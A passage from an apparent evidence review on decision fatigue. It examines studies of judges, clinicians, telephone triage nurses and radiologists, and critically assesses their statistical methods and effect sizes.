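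The researchers offer two reasons why arraignments and trials might differ. Judges decide arraignments quickly, on a rough impression of the driver and the offence, but at trial they have to weigh evidence. The stakes are also lower at arraignment, because a driver can still contest the charge later. The number of decisions may also matter. One judge told the researchers that forty plea hearings can fit into an hour, so three hours of arraignments could involve more than a hundred decisions, compared with two or three in three hours of trials. If hours of work alone wore judges down, trials late in a session should have shown a decline too. However, there were far fewer trials, so the researchers could have missed a small effect.

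The order of cases could also have contributed to the fall in dismissals during the session. Court staff and lawyers said the order was random and did not depend on the number or severity of the charges. But clerks set the order as they processed drivers' cases that day. If better-prepared drivers tended to reach the clerks first, dismissals would fall regardless of the judge's condition.

In the raw hourly figures, the share of charges dismissed fell from 20% to 14% during the morning, jumped to 28% after lunch and then dropped to 13%. At least part of the jump probably came from judges hearing different cases after lunch. A rest at lunch could explain a rebound, but it should return judges only to about where they started the day, and the early-afternoon rate was well above the early-morning one.

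### Fasting and lost sleep

*Ramadan Fasting Increases Judicial Leniency in Judges from Pakistan and India* (Mehmood, Seror and Chen, 2023) found that fasting made judges more lenient, the opposite of what we would expect if hunger made them harsher. During Ramadan, observant Muslims do not eat or drink from dawn to sunset. The length of the fast depends on latitude and the season. On a single day, it can differ by up to two hours between Indian districts. Courts in both countries assign criminal cases to judges at random, subject to workload, so Muslim and non-Muslim judges in the same place should receive similar cases.

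The study covered 5,846 cases from Pakistan and 372,052 from India. Each extra hour of fasting raised Muslim judges' acquittal rate by about 4 percentage points in Pakistan (p = 0.04) and 7 points in India (p = 0.07). For non-Muslim judges, who served as the comparison group, the estimates were 1 point in Pakistan and 3 points in India, and neither was significant.

This evidence is weaker than the size of the sample suggests. Only about 24,000 of the cases came before Muslim judges. The gap between the two groups of judges was about 3 points in each country. Judging by the standard errors, the margin of error for that gap is about 6 points in Pakistan and 8 in India. *A Computational and Robustness Reproduction* (Wu, 2026) reran the analysis and obtained the same figures. The Pakistani result held up under several changes of method, but it was no longer significant when Wu allowed for similarities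 among cases decided in the same month. This check is important because the Pakistani records give only the month of each decision. Wu still judges the finding robust overall.

Mehmood and colleagues also looked for signs of error, which most court studies do not. Higher courts overturned 22% of the original decisions in the 19,914 Indian cases that reached them. Each extra hour of fasting lowered that rate by about 1 percentage point for decisions by Muslim judges, relative to those by non-Muslim judges. The people Muslim judges acquitted after longer fasts were also no more likely to face a new criminal case. Both results suggest that the extra acquittals were not careless. But only appealed cases reach higher courts, and a judge who acquits more people gives prosecutors more to appeal and defendants less. If prosecutors' appeals succeed less often, reversals would fall even if the judge's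 accuracy had not changed. The researchers corrected statistically for which cases reach appeal and still found fewer reversals.

The study cannot isolate the effect of hunger, let alone fatigue. Ramadan combines hunger with prayer, disturbed sleep and a religious duty of restraint, and a longer fast extends the religious observance as well as the hunger. Comparing Muslim with non-Muslim judges doesn't separate these influences, because they all affect the Muslim judges. In the news report *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient* (2023), one of the researchers suggested that the cause might be the idea of clemency in the ritual, and Mehmood said that judges in Pakistan agreed they were "too lenient" during the month. In India the higher acquittal rate seemed to last for several months after Ramadan, which hunger would not explain, though that estimate was imprecise. The data also don't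 include the time of day of each ruling, so they cannot show whether judges became more or less lenient as the day went on.

Researchers have also disputed the effect of lost sleep. Cho, Barnes and Guanara (2017), in *Sleepy Punishers Are Harsh Punishers*, reported that US federal judges gave sentences about 5% longer on the Monday after the clocks go forward, when they were short of sleep, than on the Mondays before and after. Spamann (2017), in *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?*, reanalysed the data and found no significant effect. The original result was statistically significant only because of how the researchers had transformed a variable and which cases they had left out, and a second measure of harshness gave an estimate in the opposite direction.

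### A lasting cut in workload

These studies concern changes within a day, a month or a single night, but a judge with too many cases may also give each one less attention all year round. *Manna from Heaven for Judges* describes a natural experiment in Israel, where the authorities appointed six senior registrars in two of the six magistrates' court districts in 2012. They chose the districts for reasons unrelated to the judges' performance. The number of civil cases per judge fell substantially in those districts. Judges then put more resources into each case, and plaintiffs won more often.

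This is better evidence about workload than the hourly records, since the lighter load did not coincide with a particular time of day. It also suggests that rescheduling breaks would not fix a court with too few judges. But more wins for plaintiffs do not prove that the judgments became more accurate.

### Whether the decisions were right

When American judges' decisions changed within a session, they became harsher, by about 6 points in the arraignment court and 12 in Arkansas. Neither figure shows whether the judges made more mistakes, because a judge who releases fewer people will jail more defendants who would have returned to court but also release fewer who would not have.

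In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk-prediction software, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain why the mistakes are hard to count. Researchers can see whether a released defendant returned to court, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. They cannot assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, because the judge may have noticed something in court that the records omit. Judges also differ in which kind of error they consider worse, so a strict judge is not necessarily a poor one.

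Random assignment partly solves this problem because it gives similar defendants to judges of differing strictness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that used it to examine bail decisions. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, including many who were unlikely to cause trouble, rather than just the next-riskiest. If judges become stricter in the same indiscriminate way before lunch, some of the additional detentions are mistakes.

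Court records could help show whether judges became worse at deciding whom to release as a session went on, or only stricter. If they only became stricter, the smaller group they released late should miss fewer court dates than the group they released early. If the late group missed just as many, the judges would have jailed more people without improving attendance among those they released, which would suggest that they had become worse at telling who would return. Shroff and Vamvourellis analysed whom the judges released and how often they agreed with prosecutors, but not whether the released defendants came back.

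## Clinic appointments and nurse telephone triage

Some medical decisions come closer to having a right answer than parole or bail rulings do. Antibiotics do nothing against the viruses that cause colds, so prescribing them for a cold is a mistake at any time of day. Clinics also record the time of every order. Much of the evidence for decision fatigue in medicine comes from these records, while the best evidence against it comes from a Swedish telephone advice line.

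### Antibiotics for respiratory infections

In 2014 the Boston physician Jeffrey Linder and colleagues published a short study of adults who saw a primary care clinician about an acute respiratory infection. It covered 21,867 visits to 204 clinicians at 23 practices, in two daily sessions, 8 a.m. to noon and 1 p.m. to 5 p.m. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics in 44% of visits. They were 1% more likely to do so in the second hour of a session than in the first, 14% more likely in the third and 26% more likely in the fourth, according to The New York Times' *doctors and decision fatigue* (2014).

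The 26% is almost certainly a rise in the odds of a prescription, so the effect is smaller than it sounds. If the share of patients with a prescription averaged 44% and had itself risen by 26%, the gap between the first and fourth hours would be about 10 percentage points. Linder put the gap at about 5 points in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Doctors more likely to prescribe antibiotics later in the day*.

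About 65% of the visits were for conditions such as colds, flu and acute bronchitis, for which guidelines never recommend antibiotics. For these visits, the prescribing rate rose from about 26% at 8 a.m. to 33% at 11 a.m., fell to 31% at 1 p.m. and reached 34% at 4 p.m., according to a physician's summary, *antibiotic overprescribing* (2014). Most of these prescriptions were probably mistakes, since the researchers had excluded patients with chronic illnesses or another acute diagnosis. The four rates average 31%, so if doctors had prescribed at the 8 a.m. rate all day, they would have avoided only about one in six of these prescriptions.

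Doctors also fall behind schedule during a session, and it takes longer to explain why an antibiotic won't help than to prescribe one. Linder argued that if hurry were the cause, prescribing would have spiked just before the end of each session instead of climbing steadily. But delays also build up steadily, so a gradual rise fits either explanation.

The early-afternoon rate is harder to explain by fatigue. Kathryn Doyle reported in *'Decision fatigue' may lead to unnecessary antibiotics* that many of these doctors worked only one session a day, so some of those seeing patients at 1 p.m. had just started. Yet the rate of needless prescriptions was about 5 percentage points higher then than at 8 a.m. Doctors who had already worked all morning may have raised the rate, or the afternoon's patients and doctors may have differed from the morning's.

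Later research on antibiotics is mixed. The medical-records company athenahealth described an analysis of more than 175,000 visits for respiratory infections on its network. Doctors were 13% more likely to prescribe an antibiotic at the 13th appointment of the day and 19% more likely by the 24th. But *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) found no steady rise in prescribing among 95,809 Israeli soldiers with upper respiratory infections. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to 9.7% of those seen at 8 a.m., 9.6% at noon, 8.3% at 1 p.m. and 8.8% at 4 p.m.

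Gutman and colleagues still concluded that decision fatigue affected the doctors, because other decisions did change. Across about 2 million visits, the share of soldiers given sick leave fell from 12.4% at 8 a.m. to 8.0% at 4 p.m., and emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0%. They suggest that tired doctors choose what suits the army, which is to refuse leave. Linder explained the antibiotic results by proposing that tired doctors give patients what they want, but that would lead to more sick leave later in the day. A simpler possibility is that soldiers who wake up ill go to the clinic first thing. The researchers adjusted for differences between doctors but not for how sick the patients were.

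### Cancer-screening orders

In *Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Clinician Ordering*, Hsiang, Mehta and colleagues (2019) examined whether doctors ordered routine cancer tests. They used two years of records from 33 practices in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, covering 19,254 women due for breast screening and 33,468 people due for colorectal screening. They excluded visits for acute illness.

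Doctors ordered breast screening for 63.7% of eligible women at 8 a.m. and 48.7% at 11 a.m. The rate rose to 56.2% at noon and ended the day at about 47.8%. The ordering rate for colorectal screening fell from 36.5% at 8 a.m. to 23.4% at 5 p.m. The share of women who completed breast screening within a year also fell, from 33.2% of those seen at 8 a.m. to 17.8% of those seen at 5 p.m., which suggests that later visits did not fully make up for missed orders. Some women may have been screened elsewhere, which the records would not show.

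The researchers then compared each doctor's later appointments with that doctor's earlier ones and adjusted for patients' age, income, insurance and other illnesses. The table gives the odds of an order relative to 8 a.m.

| Appointment time | Breast screening | Colorectal screening |
|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | 1 | 1 |
| 10 a.m. | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 11 a.m. | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Noon | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 1 p.m. | 0.64 | 0.68 |
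| 3 p.m. | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 4 p.m. | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 5 p.m. | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The adjustment removes most of the recovery at noon. The odds of a breast-screening order barely rose between 11 a.m. and noon, and the odds of a colorectal-screening order fell further. The unadjusted rebound therefore came largely from which doctors and patients had noon appointments. The odds improved somewhat by 1 p.m. but never returned to their 8 a.m. level.

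The odds held steady from 1 p.m. to 3 p.m. and then dropped at 4 p.m., which also doesn't look much like gradual exhaustion. If each decision wore the doctor down a little, the decline should have started earlier. A sudden drop fits better with a doctor who is behind schedule or a patient who wants to go home, and Hsiang and colleagues mention both possibilities. They also suggest that after hearing several patients decline screening, a doctor may become less likely to raise it with the next one.

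A change in routine had a larger effect than the time of day. *Association of an Active Choice Intervention in the Electronic Health Record* evaluated an electronic prompt for medical assistants. Orders for breast screening rose by 22 percentage points compared with practices without the prompt. The drop between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. in the earlier study was 16 points.

Averages over many doctors can also hide large differences between them. *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making* (Trinh, Hoover and Sonnenberg, 2021) compared 20 doctors' first and last hours of the day, using 3,342 appointments. Sixteen of the doctors ordered more diagnostic tests per patient in the first hour, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.012). But the difference was statistically significant for only four doctors, and one of those four ordered more tests in the last hour, more than 21 per patient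 compared with about 15 in the first. Fewer tests may not mean worse care, since Trinh and colleagues cite estimates that between 10% and 50% of tests are unnecessary.

### Doctors who are running late

To separate hurry from fatigue, researchers need to know how far behind schedule each appointment started. Neprash and Barnett (2019), in *Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Opioid Prescribing*, had that information for most of 678,319 appointments with 5,603 primary care doctors. All the patients had a new painful condition and no opioid prescription in the past year. They had also all booked more than 48 hours ahead, so urgent cases added at the end of the day could not distort the results.

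Doctors prescribed opioids at 4.0% of their first three appointments of the day and 5.3% of their 19th to 21st, after adjustment for patients' characteristics and each doctor's usual habits. If the early rate had lasted all day, they would have written 4,459 fewer opioid prescriptions, or about 14% of the total. Referrals for physical therapy and prescriptions for milder painkillers such as ibuprofen hardly changed. This fits the idea that an opioid prescription is a quick way to end a difficult conversation.

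Neprash and Barnett then compared appointments that began in the same hour of the day but were late by different amounts. The opioid rate was 4.4% when the doctor was less than 10 minutes late and 5.2% when the doctor was at least an hour late, so running late matters even when the hour is the same. Lateness probably doesn't explain all of the 1.3-point rise between the start and end of the day, though. Even a delay of at least an hour goes with a smaller rise than that, and a delay of 30 to 39 minutes goes with a rise of only 0.4 points. Lateness alone could produce the full increase only if doctors typically ended the day far more than an hour behind.

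Even this comparison can't fully separate the two causes. Doctors often run late because earlier patients had complicated problems, which are also tiring to deal with. A doctor who is an hour behind may also have skipped lunch.

Other research gives less support to either explanation for opioids. *The association between primary care appointment lengths and opioid prescribing* examined five clinics in the American Midwest. Appointments of 15 minutes did not lead to more opioid prescriptions than longer ones, and they made a prescription less likely for patients with acute pain who were not already taking opioids. A visit scheduled to be short may put less pressure on a doctor than one that starts 40 minutes late, and clinics may give the shorter slots to simpler cases. In *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) predicted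 that Australian doctors would prescribe more opioids and benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) as they saw more patients, but found no convincing evidence that they did.

### Swedish nurses at the start and end of a shift

Andersson and colleagues ran the strongest test of decision fatigue in this field. They studied nurses on 1177, Sweden's national medical advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone in person, from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately"). The work is repetitive and intense. Nurses take an average of 21 calls in a shift of six to eight hours, with less than five minutes between calls.

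The study was a registered report, a form of preregistration in which a journal reviews and accepts the plan in advance. The researchers developed the plan using 203,100 earlier judgments. The new data covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses at three regional centres in the autumns of 2021 and 2022. Some of the team had previously reported that orthopaedic surgeons became less likely to recommend an operation during a half-day clinic: the rate fell from about 40% to 20%. The researchers designed the new study to detect an effect half that size, equivalent to a d of 0.2.

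They predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, because sending a caller to a doctor is the safe choice when the nurse hasn't asked enough questions to rule out something serious. They also predicted that tired nurses would fall back more often on their usual rating, defined as the one each nurse gave most often for that type of complaint.

The main comparison used 9,648 calls from weekday afternoons, when the two shifts overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had been at work for an average of 6.5 hours and had taken an average of 25.6 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and 4.2 calls for those on the afternoon shift. Calls went to available nurses almost at random, and the same nurses rotated between the two shifts.

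The second comparison covered 4,940 calls, in busy sequences of at least five calls before and five after a break of 8 to 40 minutes. If rest restores judgment, ratings should have been lower after the break, and nurses should have relied less on their usual rating.

| Comparison | Urgency rating (d) | Odds of giving the usual rating |
|---|---|---|
| End of shift against start of shift | 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) | 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) |
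| Before a break against after it | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) |

The numbers in brackets are 95% intervals. Nurses near the end of a shift rated calls slightly more urgent, by 0.07 points on the five-level scale. This is equivalent to raising one call in 14 by one level, or one in seven at the top of the interval. With an odds ratio of 1.07, a nurse who gives the usual rating 48% of the time when fresh gives it just under 50% of the time when tired. Both differences around breaks went in the opposite direction from the prediction.

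Andersson and colleagues summarised the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

Bayes factor for no effect = P(data, if there is no effect) / P(data, if fatigue has the predicted effect)

In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had one. The researchers had set a ratio of 10 as their standard for conclusive evidence.

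These figures overstate the evidence for no effect, because a Bayes factor depends on which effect sizes the researchers treat as plausible before seeing the data. They used a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 for a scale that runs only from 0 to 4, which put almost 70% of the weight on changes larger than the whole scale. A hypothesis that gives so much weight to impossible effects predicts the data badly, so the comparison strongly favors "no effect".

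A fairer comparison would use a prior scaled to roughly the effect sizes the study was designed to detect. With the prior's standard deviation set to a d of 0.2 for urgency and an odds ratio of 1.5 for the usual rating, the published estimates give quite different Bayes factors. The two tests around breaks still favour no effect, by about 14 to 1 for urgency and 10 to 1 for the usual rating. Between shifts, the test for the usual rating favours no effect by only about 2 to 1, and the test for urgency slightly favours fatigue, by about 1.4 to 1.

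The intervals are therefore a better guide than the Bayes factors. They leave room for a small effect, but they show that six hours of demanding calls changed the average urgency rating by no more than about d = 0.1, half the size of the effect the researchers were looking for.

Other signs of fatigue were equally weak. Nurses near the end of a shift consulted colleagues or outside experts about as often as those who had just started. Calls near the end of a shift were about 15 seconds shorter than calls at the start, but calls before a break were about 16 seconds longer than calls after it, so it is unclear whether tired nurses speed up or slow down.

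### A daily trend that could pass for fatigue

In the Swedish data, nurses also gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. Earlier researchers had taken this kind of trend as evidence of fatigue. With a sample this large, researchers who knew only the hour of each call could have published the rise as a clear case of decision fatigue. Julia Allan and colleagues had reported that nurses on a medical helpline made more cautious decisions the longer they had worked since their last break.

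Case mix explains the Swedish trend better than fatigue does. Chest pain is more urgent than a sore throat, and the supplement by Andersson and colleagues shows that different complaints peak at different hours. Ordinary clinics also close in the evening, which may change who phones and where a nurse can send them. Sorting calls by their position in a nurse's shift doesn't separate fatigue from case mix, because later calls in a shift also come later in the day. The highest rating became more common with each successive call on afternoon and night shifts but not on morning shifts, although fatigue should have produced a rise on all three.

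The contrast with the clinics also fits the idea that hurry contributes to the change in doctors' decisions late in a session. A doctor with booked appointments falls further behind as the session goes on. On the advice line, a long queue puts the same pressure on a nurse who has just arrived as on one who is about to leave. Fresh and tired nurses shared the queue, and their decisions hardly differed. But the jobs differ in other ways too, and the software that guided nurses through a caller's symptoms may have kept their judgments steady.

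The study provides limited evidence about error-checking. It measured the nurses' choices but not whether they were right, because the researchers didn't know how urgently each caller needed care. If tired nurses rated some serious cases too low and some trivial ones too high, the average could stay the same. The comparison of usual ratings would reveal those mistakes only if they shifted ratings towards a nurse's most common one. The researchers also inferred breaks from gaps between calls, but nurses may have spent some of those gaps on paperwork. The shifts overlapped in the afternoon, so the results don't show how nurses perform overnight.

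### How often studies find an effect

Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, searched eight databases and found 82 relevant studies, 72 of them quantitative. They reported significant evidence of decision fatigue in 45% of the cases where studies tested for it. The positive results covered diagnosis, test orders, prescriptions and treatment.

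If fatigue had no effect and every test were sound, only about 5% of results should be significant, so 45% is far too many for chance alone to explain. But a significant result may only mean that decisions changed over time, as the urgency ratings on the Swedish line did. Researchers are also more likely to publish a trend than the absence of one. However, some of the remaining 55% may have come from studies too small to detect a real effect. Counting significant results also doesn't show how large the effects are.

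Maier and colleagues graded the studies with standard quality checklists. Their main criticism was that researchers had defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it poorly. They propose defining it more clearly, as a tendency towards less effortful decisions as the burden of earlier ones accumulates. This would make studies easier to compare, but researchers would still have to show that the earlier decisions caused the change. A doctor might stop offering mammograms at 4 p.m. because the waiting room is full, for example, rather than because of the decisions made earlier that day.

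### Patient load on hospital wards

Hospitalists, doctors who care only for hospital inpatients, often work about a week without a day off. In *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine*, Kruer, Boyd and colleagues (2025) tested whether hospitalists' decisions got worse over that week. They followed 43 hospitalists at two Indiana hospitals for a total of 1,306 working days in early 2022, with a median of 13 patients a day.

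The researchers had no agreed measure of decision fatigue on a ward, so they chose five events that might reflect it. These were drugs prescribed together despite having opposite effects, dangerously low blood sugar, and possibly unnecessary blood transfusions, head scans and substitutes for penicillin. At least one event occurred on 23% of days. Each additional day of work raised the odds of an event by an estimated 2%, which was not statistically significant. Each additional patient raised them by 10.7%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 20%. On days with more than 13 patients, the odds were 58% higher than on other days.

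Kruer and colleagues conclude that heavy workloads may threaten the quality of care. That may be true, but their main figure doesn't demonstrate it, because they counted whether any event happened on a given day. A doctor with more patients has more chances for something to go wrong, even if each patient gets equally good care. If every patient has the same independent chance p of an event, then with n patients

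chance of at least one event = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a doctor sees 13 patients in a day and the chance of at least one event that day is 23%, the chance per patient is about 2%. At the same rate, a fourteenth patient raises the daily chance to about 24% and the odds by about 9%, which is nearly all of the 10.7% increase the researchers found. To show that busy doctors make worse decisions, the researchers would need to find more events per patient on busier days.

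The result for days worked also offers limited reassurance, because the interval includes increases of up to 9% a day in the odds of an event. At that rate, the odds would be about two-thirds higher on the seventh day than on the first. The study also compared whole days, so it could not have detected a decline between morning and evening.

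## Reading mammograms and other scans

Breast screening allows a more direct test of whether people catch fewer faults the longer they work, because biopsies and later diagnoses show which women had cancer. It also resembles checking a mostly reliable AI system, because only about 1% of the women have cancer and readers spend most of their time looking at healthy breasts.

### The CO-OPS trial

In England, two readers separately examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. The images come in batches, each from one machine on one day, and both readers normally go through a batch in the same order. If readers tire over a batch, both will be tired when they reach the last images. Having one reader work in reverse order would mean that the images at either end were seen by one fresh reader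 and one tired one.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in the CO-OPS trial, reported in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*. The trial covered 1,194,147 women, 360 readers and 46 screening centres, and the median batch contained 35 women. Just before a reader opened a batch, software randomly assigned its two readers the same order or opposite orders. In half of the same-order batches both readers worked backwards, so a reader going backwards could not tell which group the batch was in.

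Earlier records from eight centres had suggested that two readers would find one extra cancer for every 2,000 women if they read the same mammograms in opposite orders. The researchers made the trial large enough to detect a gain of that size, but they found no significant difference.

| | Opposite orders | Same order | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
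| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

The upper end of the interval for cancers is just below the predicted gain. The order also made no difference among the first and last five women in each batch, where any effect should have been largest.

### How much reversing the order could help

The trial is weaker evidence against fatigue than its size suggests, because reversing one reader's order mostly moves the risk from some women to others. Suppose two readers each catch 80% of cancers at the start of a batch and 70% at the end, with a steady fall in between, and their misses are independent. If they work in the same order, both miss 4% of cancers at the start (0.2 × 0.2) and 9% at the end (0.3 × 0.3). If one works backwards, both miss 6% at either end (0.2 × 0.3). Reversing the order therefore lowers the share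 of cancers missed by both readers by 3 percentage points at the end of the batch but raises it by 2 at the start.

Over the whole batch, if the catch rate falls steadily by D, the extra share of cancers that the pair finds is

gain = D² / 6

If each reader's catch rate falls by 10 percentage points in half an hour (D = 0.1), the gain is 0.17% of cancers, or about one extra cancer per 60,000 women screened. A gain of one per 2,000 women would require a fall of about 55 points. Readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers, which could make the gain several times larger, but it would probably still be too small for the trial to detect.

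The prediction was also ambitious compared with the total benefit of a second reader. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Dutch researchers found that adding a second reader raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women. The English researchers expected more than half that gain from changing the order alone. Their result is a good reason not to reverse the order, but readers could have tired noticeably without changing the result.

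### Fewer recalls, with little change in detection

A better test is to follow each reader through the batch, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues did in an analysis they had not planned in advance. The odds that a reader detected a cancer were almost the same for the 40th woman as for the first, with a ratio of 0.987 (95% interval 0.929 to 1.048), so the odds are unlikely to have fallen by more than about 7%.

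The share of women whom readers wanted to recall did fall, from 6.4% in first position to 4.6% in 40th. Part of this drop came from differences among the women. After adjustment for their ages and whether they had been screened before, the odds of recall fell by only 11% over 40 cases. Taylor-Phillips suggested in an interview that readers "get 'into the zone'" and improve (Madden Yee, 2016, *What's the sweet spot for batch reading mammograms?*).

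However, a stricter threshold would also reduce recalls, without any gain in sensitivity. Readers who applied it might miss few extra cancers if they had started out recalling women with very slight signs, most of whom are healthy.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) returned to the data in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, once they knew which women had developed symptoms of breast cancer within three years of a clear result. They followed readers for up to 200 cases after their last break of at least 20 minutes. Over those cases, the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24% and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. The catch rate did not change significantly.

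In the trial, the two readers of a reversed batch saw the same women in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer as they went on, so differences between the women at each end of the batch could not explain the decline. The decline also appeared when the researchers compared only sessions above a given length, so it did not come from fast, lenient readers dominating the later positions. The researchers concluded that readers had raised their threshold for recall while keeping their sensitivity, and recommended letting readers work through up to 200 cases without interruption if they wish.

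That recommendation relies on a rather imprecise estimate. The odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five further cases, with an interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Compounded from the 10th case to the 200th, this lowers the odds by about 7%, with an interval from a 20% fall to a 3% rise.

### The Norwegian decline

In *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) did find a decline in performance, using 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. The table gives their estimates, adjusted for the hour and the day of the week, and the d' values calculated from them.

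| Position in batch | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 |
| 100 | 86.9% | 4.5% | 2.82 |
| 200 | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 |
| 300 | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 |

The radiologists' ability to tell scans with cancer from scans without it, measured by d', hardly changed. If d' had stayed at 2.83, the stricter threshold alone would have lowered the catch rate to 83.6% by the 300th case, so it accounts for about five of the six percentage points lost. These catch rates are overestimates, because the researchers had no data on cancers that both radiologists missed.

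The English and Norwegian results also conflict less than they seem to. Norwegian radiologists correctly flagged 4.0 cancers per 1,000 readings at position 10 and 3.6 at position 200. This 10% fall is well inside the English interval. False alarms fell by about 15 per 1,000 between those positions, or nearly 40 fewer false alarms for each cancer no longer flagged. Whether that is worse performance depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless recall, and on how often the second reader catches what the first one missed.

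Backmann and colleagues left the first three cases of each batch out of these estimates. In those cases, radiologists correctly flagged 7.2 cancers per 1,000, nearly twice the rate after position 66, apparently because radiographers or first readers had sometimes pointed out suspicious images. Among images that a radiologist read singly, the rate was 48 per 1,000. With the first three cases included, the raw catch rate drops from 93.2% to 83.7%, so the decline looks much steeper than in the adjusted figures.

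*Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* reports that when English readers were trained on a quick form of breast MRI, their overall accuracy tended to worsen in batches of more than 50 scans. Each scan contains more images than a mammogram, so readers may tire sooner and need smaller batches.

### Batch length, expertise and unblinded readers

A likely reason English readers showed so little decline is that a mammogram stays on the screen until they have finished with it, and they choose when to take a break. Short batches don't explain the result. Forty cases take 20 to 30 minutes, by which time most of the vigilance decrement in laboratory tasks has usually appeared, and the later analysis followed many readers for over two hours.

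Expertise may matter too. All the readers in the trial were fully qualified and had to read at least 5,000 cases a year, so the trial could not compare them with beginners. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) describes experiments by Elizabeth Krupinski and colleagues that included trainees. In one, 44 radiologists and trainees looked for lung nodules before and after a day's work. Trainees' accuracy fell from 79% to 75%, but qualified radiologists' accuracy did not fall. Another experiment, on bone fractures, measured the chance that a reader finds a random abnormal image more suspicious than a random normal one. The average for the two groups combined fell slightly, from 0.885 to 0.852.

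A study of screening in Rhode Island also found an effect only among newer radiologists, but in the opposite direction from the English and Norwegian studies. RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* (2022) reports that radiologists with five years' experience or less became more likely to recall women as the day went on. When they read 3D mammograms, which contain hundreds of images, their odds of recalling a woman rose by 11.5% an hour. In Norway, *Time of day and mammographic reader performance* (2020) found that catch rates and false alarms both fell gradually through the day. Time of day therefore doesn't reliably predict whether readers will recall more women or fewer.

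The trial's second readers could also have copied the first readers' decisions, which only 16 of the 46 centres had systems to hide. At those 16 centres, detection was again 0.88% with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. The interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to 0.07 percentage points, so it does not exclude the predicted gain. Copying could therefore have hidden a benefit from reversing the order. It can't explain why detection stayed steady within batches, because that analysis used only the first readers' decisions.

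### Long and busy shifts

Studies of other scans suggest that radiologists make more mistakes late in a long shift. Hanna and colleagues, in *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy*, analysed 2,922,377 examinations at a company whose radiologists read scans remotely for hospitals. Reviewers later found 4,294 major discrepancies, a rate of 0.15%. On average, these errors came nearly nine hours into the shift, and they peaked between the 10th and 12th hours.

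Errors spread evenly over a ten-hour shift would have occurred five hours in on average, so the concentration is striking. But radiologists may not have read the same number of scans every hour, and without those numbers, the count of errors doesn't show how much the risk per scan rose.

The same study has a similar problem with workload. Shifts with a major discrepancy had an average of 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts, and the researchers concluded that high volumes go with more errors. But as with the hospitalists' patient loads, more scans mean more chances for an error. With a small constant risk per scan, the average volume of the shifts that contain an error should be

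mean + SD² / mean = 67.6 + 60.2² / 67.6 ≈ 121

where SD is the standard deviation of volume across all shifts. The actual average of 119 is almost exactly what a constant risk predicts, so this comparison gives no sign that busy radiologists were less accurate.

Taylor-Phillips and Stinton also describe a smaller study that gives better evidence about late hours, of ten trainees on shifts of more than ten hours. The trainees made major errors in 2% of reports in the last two hours of a shift and in 1% earlier on. These are rates per report, so a larger number of reports late in the shift can't explain the difference. The trainees may still have had harder cases in the last two hours, or worked those hours at a worse time of night.

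In *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (2024), Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues calculated errors per 1,000 brain and spine scans at an American teaching hospital.

| Scans in the shift | Errors per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
| 19 or fewer | 1.34 |
| 20 to 28 | 1.88 |
| 29 or more | 2.60 |
| 67 to 90 | 3.03 |

The error rate on shifts with 67 to 90 scans was 2.3 times the rate on shifts with 19 or fewer. On a nine-hour shift, a doctor has 28 minutes per scan with 19 scans but only six with 90, so hurry alone could explain the whole difference, without any fatigue. The researchers did not adjust for the length of the shift or the difficulty of the scans. They also chose the cutoffs that separated the groups most clearly, which tends to exaggerate differences. They could count only errors that someone later found, and if the busiest shifts handled more emergencies, doctors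 may have re-examined those patients sooner and found more mistakes.

Ivanovic and colleagues recommend a limit of 19 to 26 scans a shift. The evidence supports giving radiologists more time per scan, but not such an exact limit, particularly because the radiologists' shifts varied from 6 to 12 hours.

### Night work

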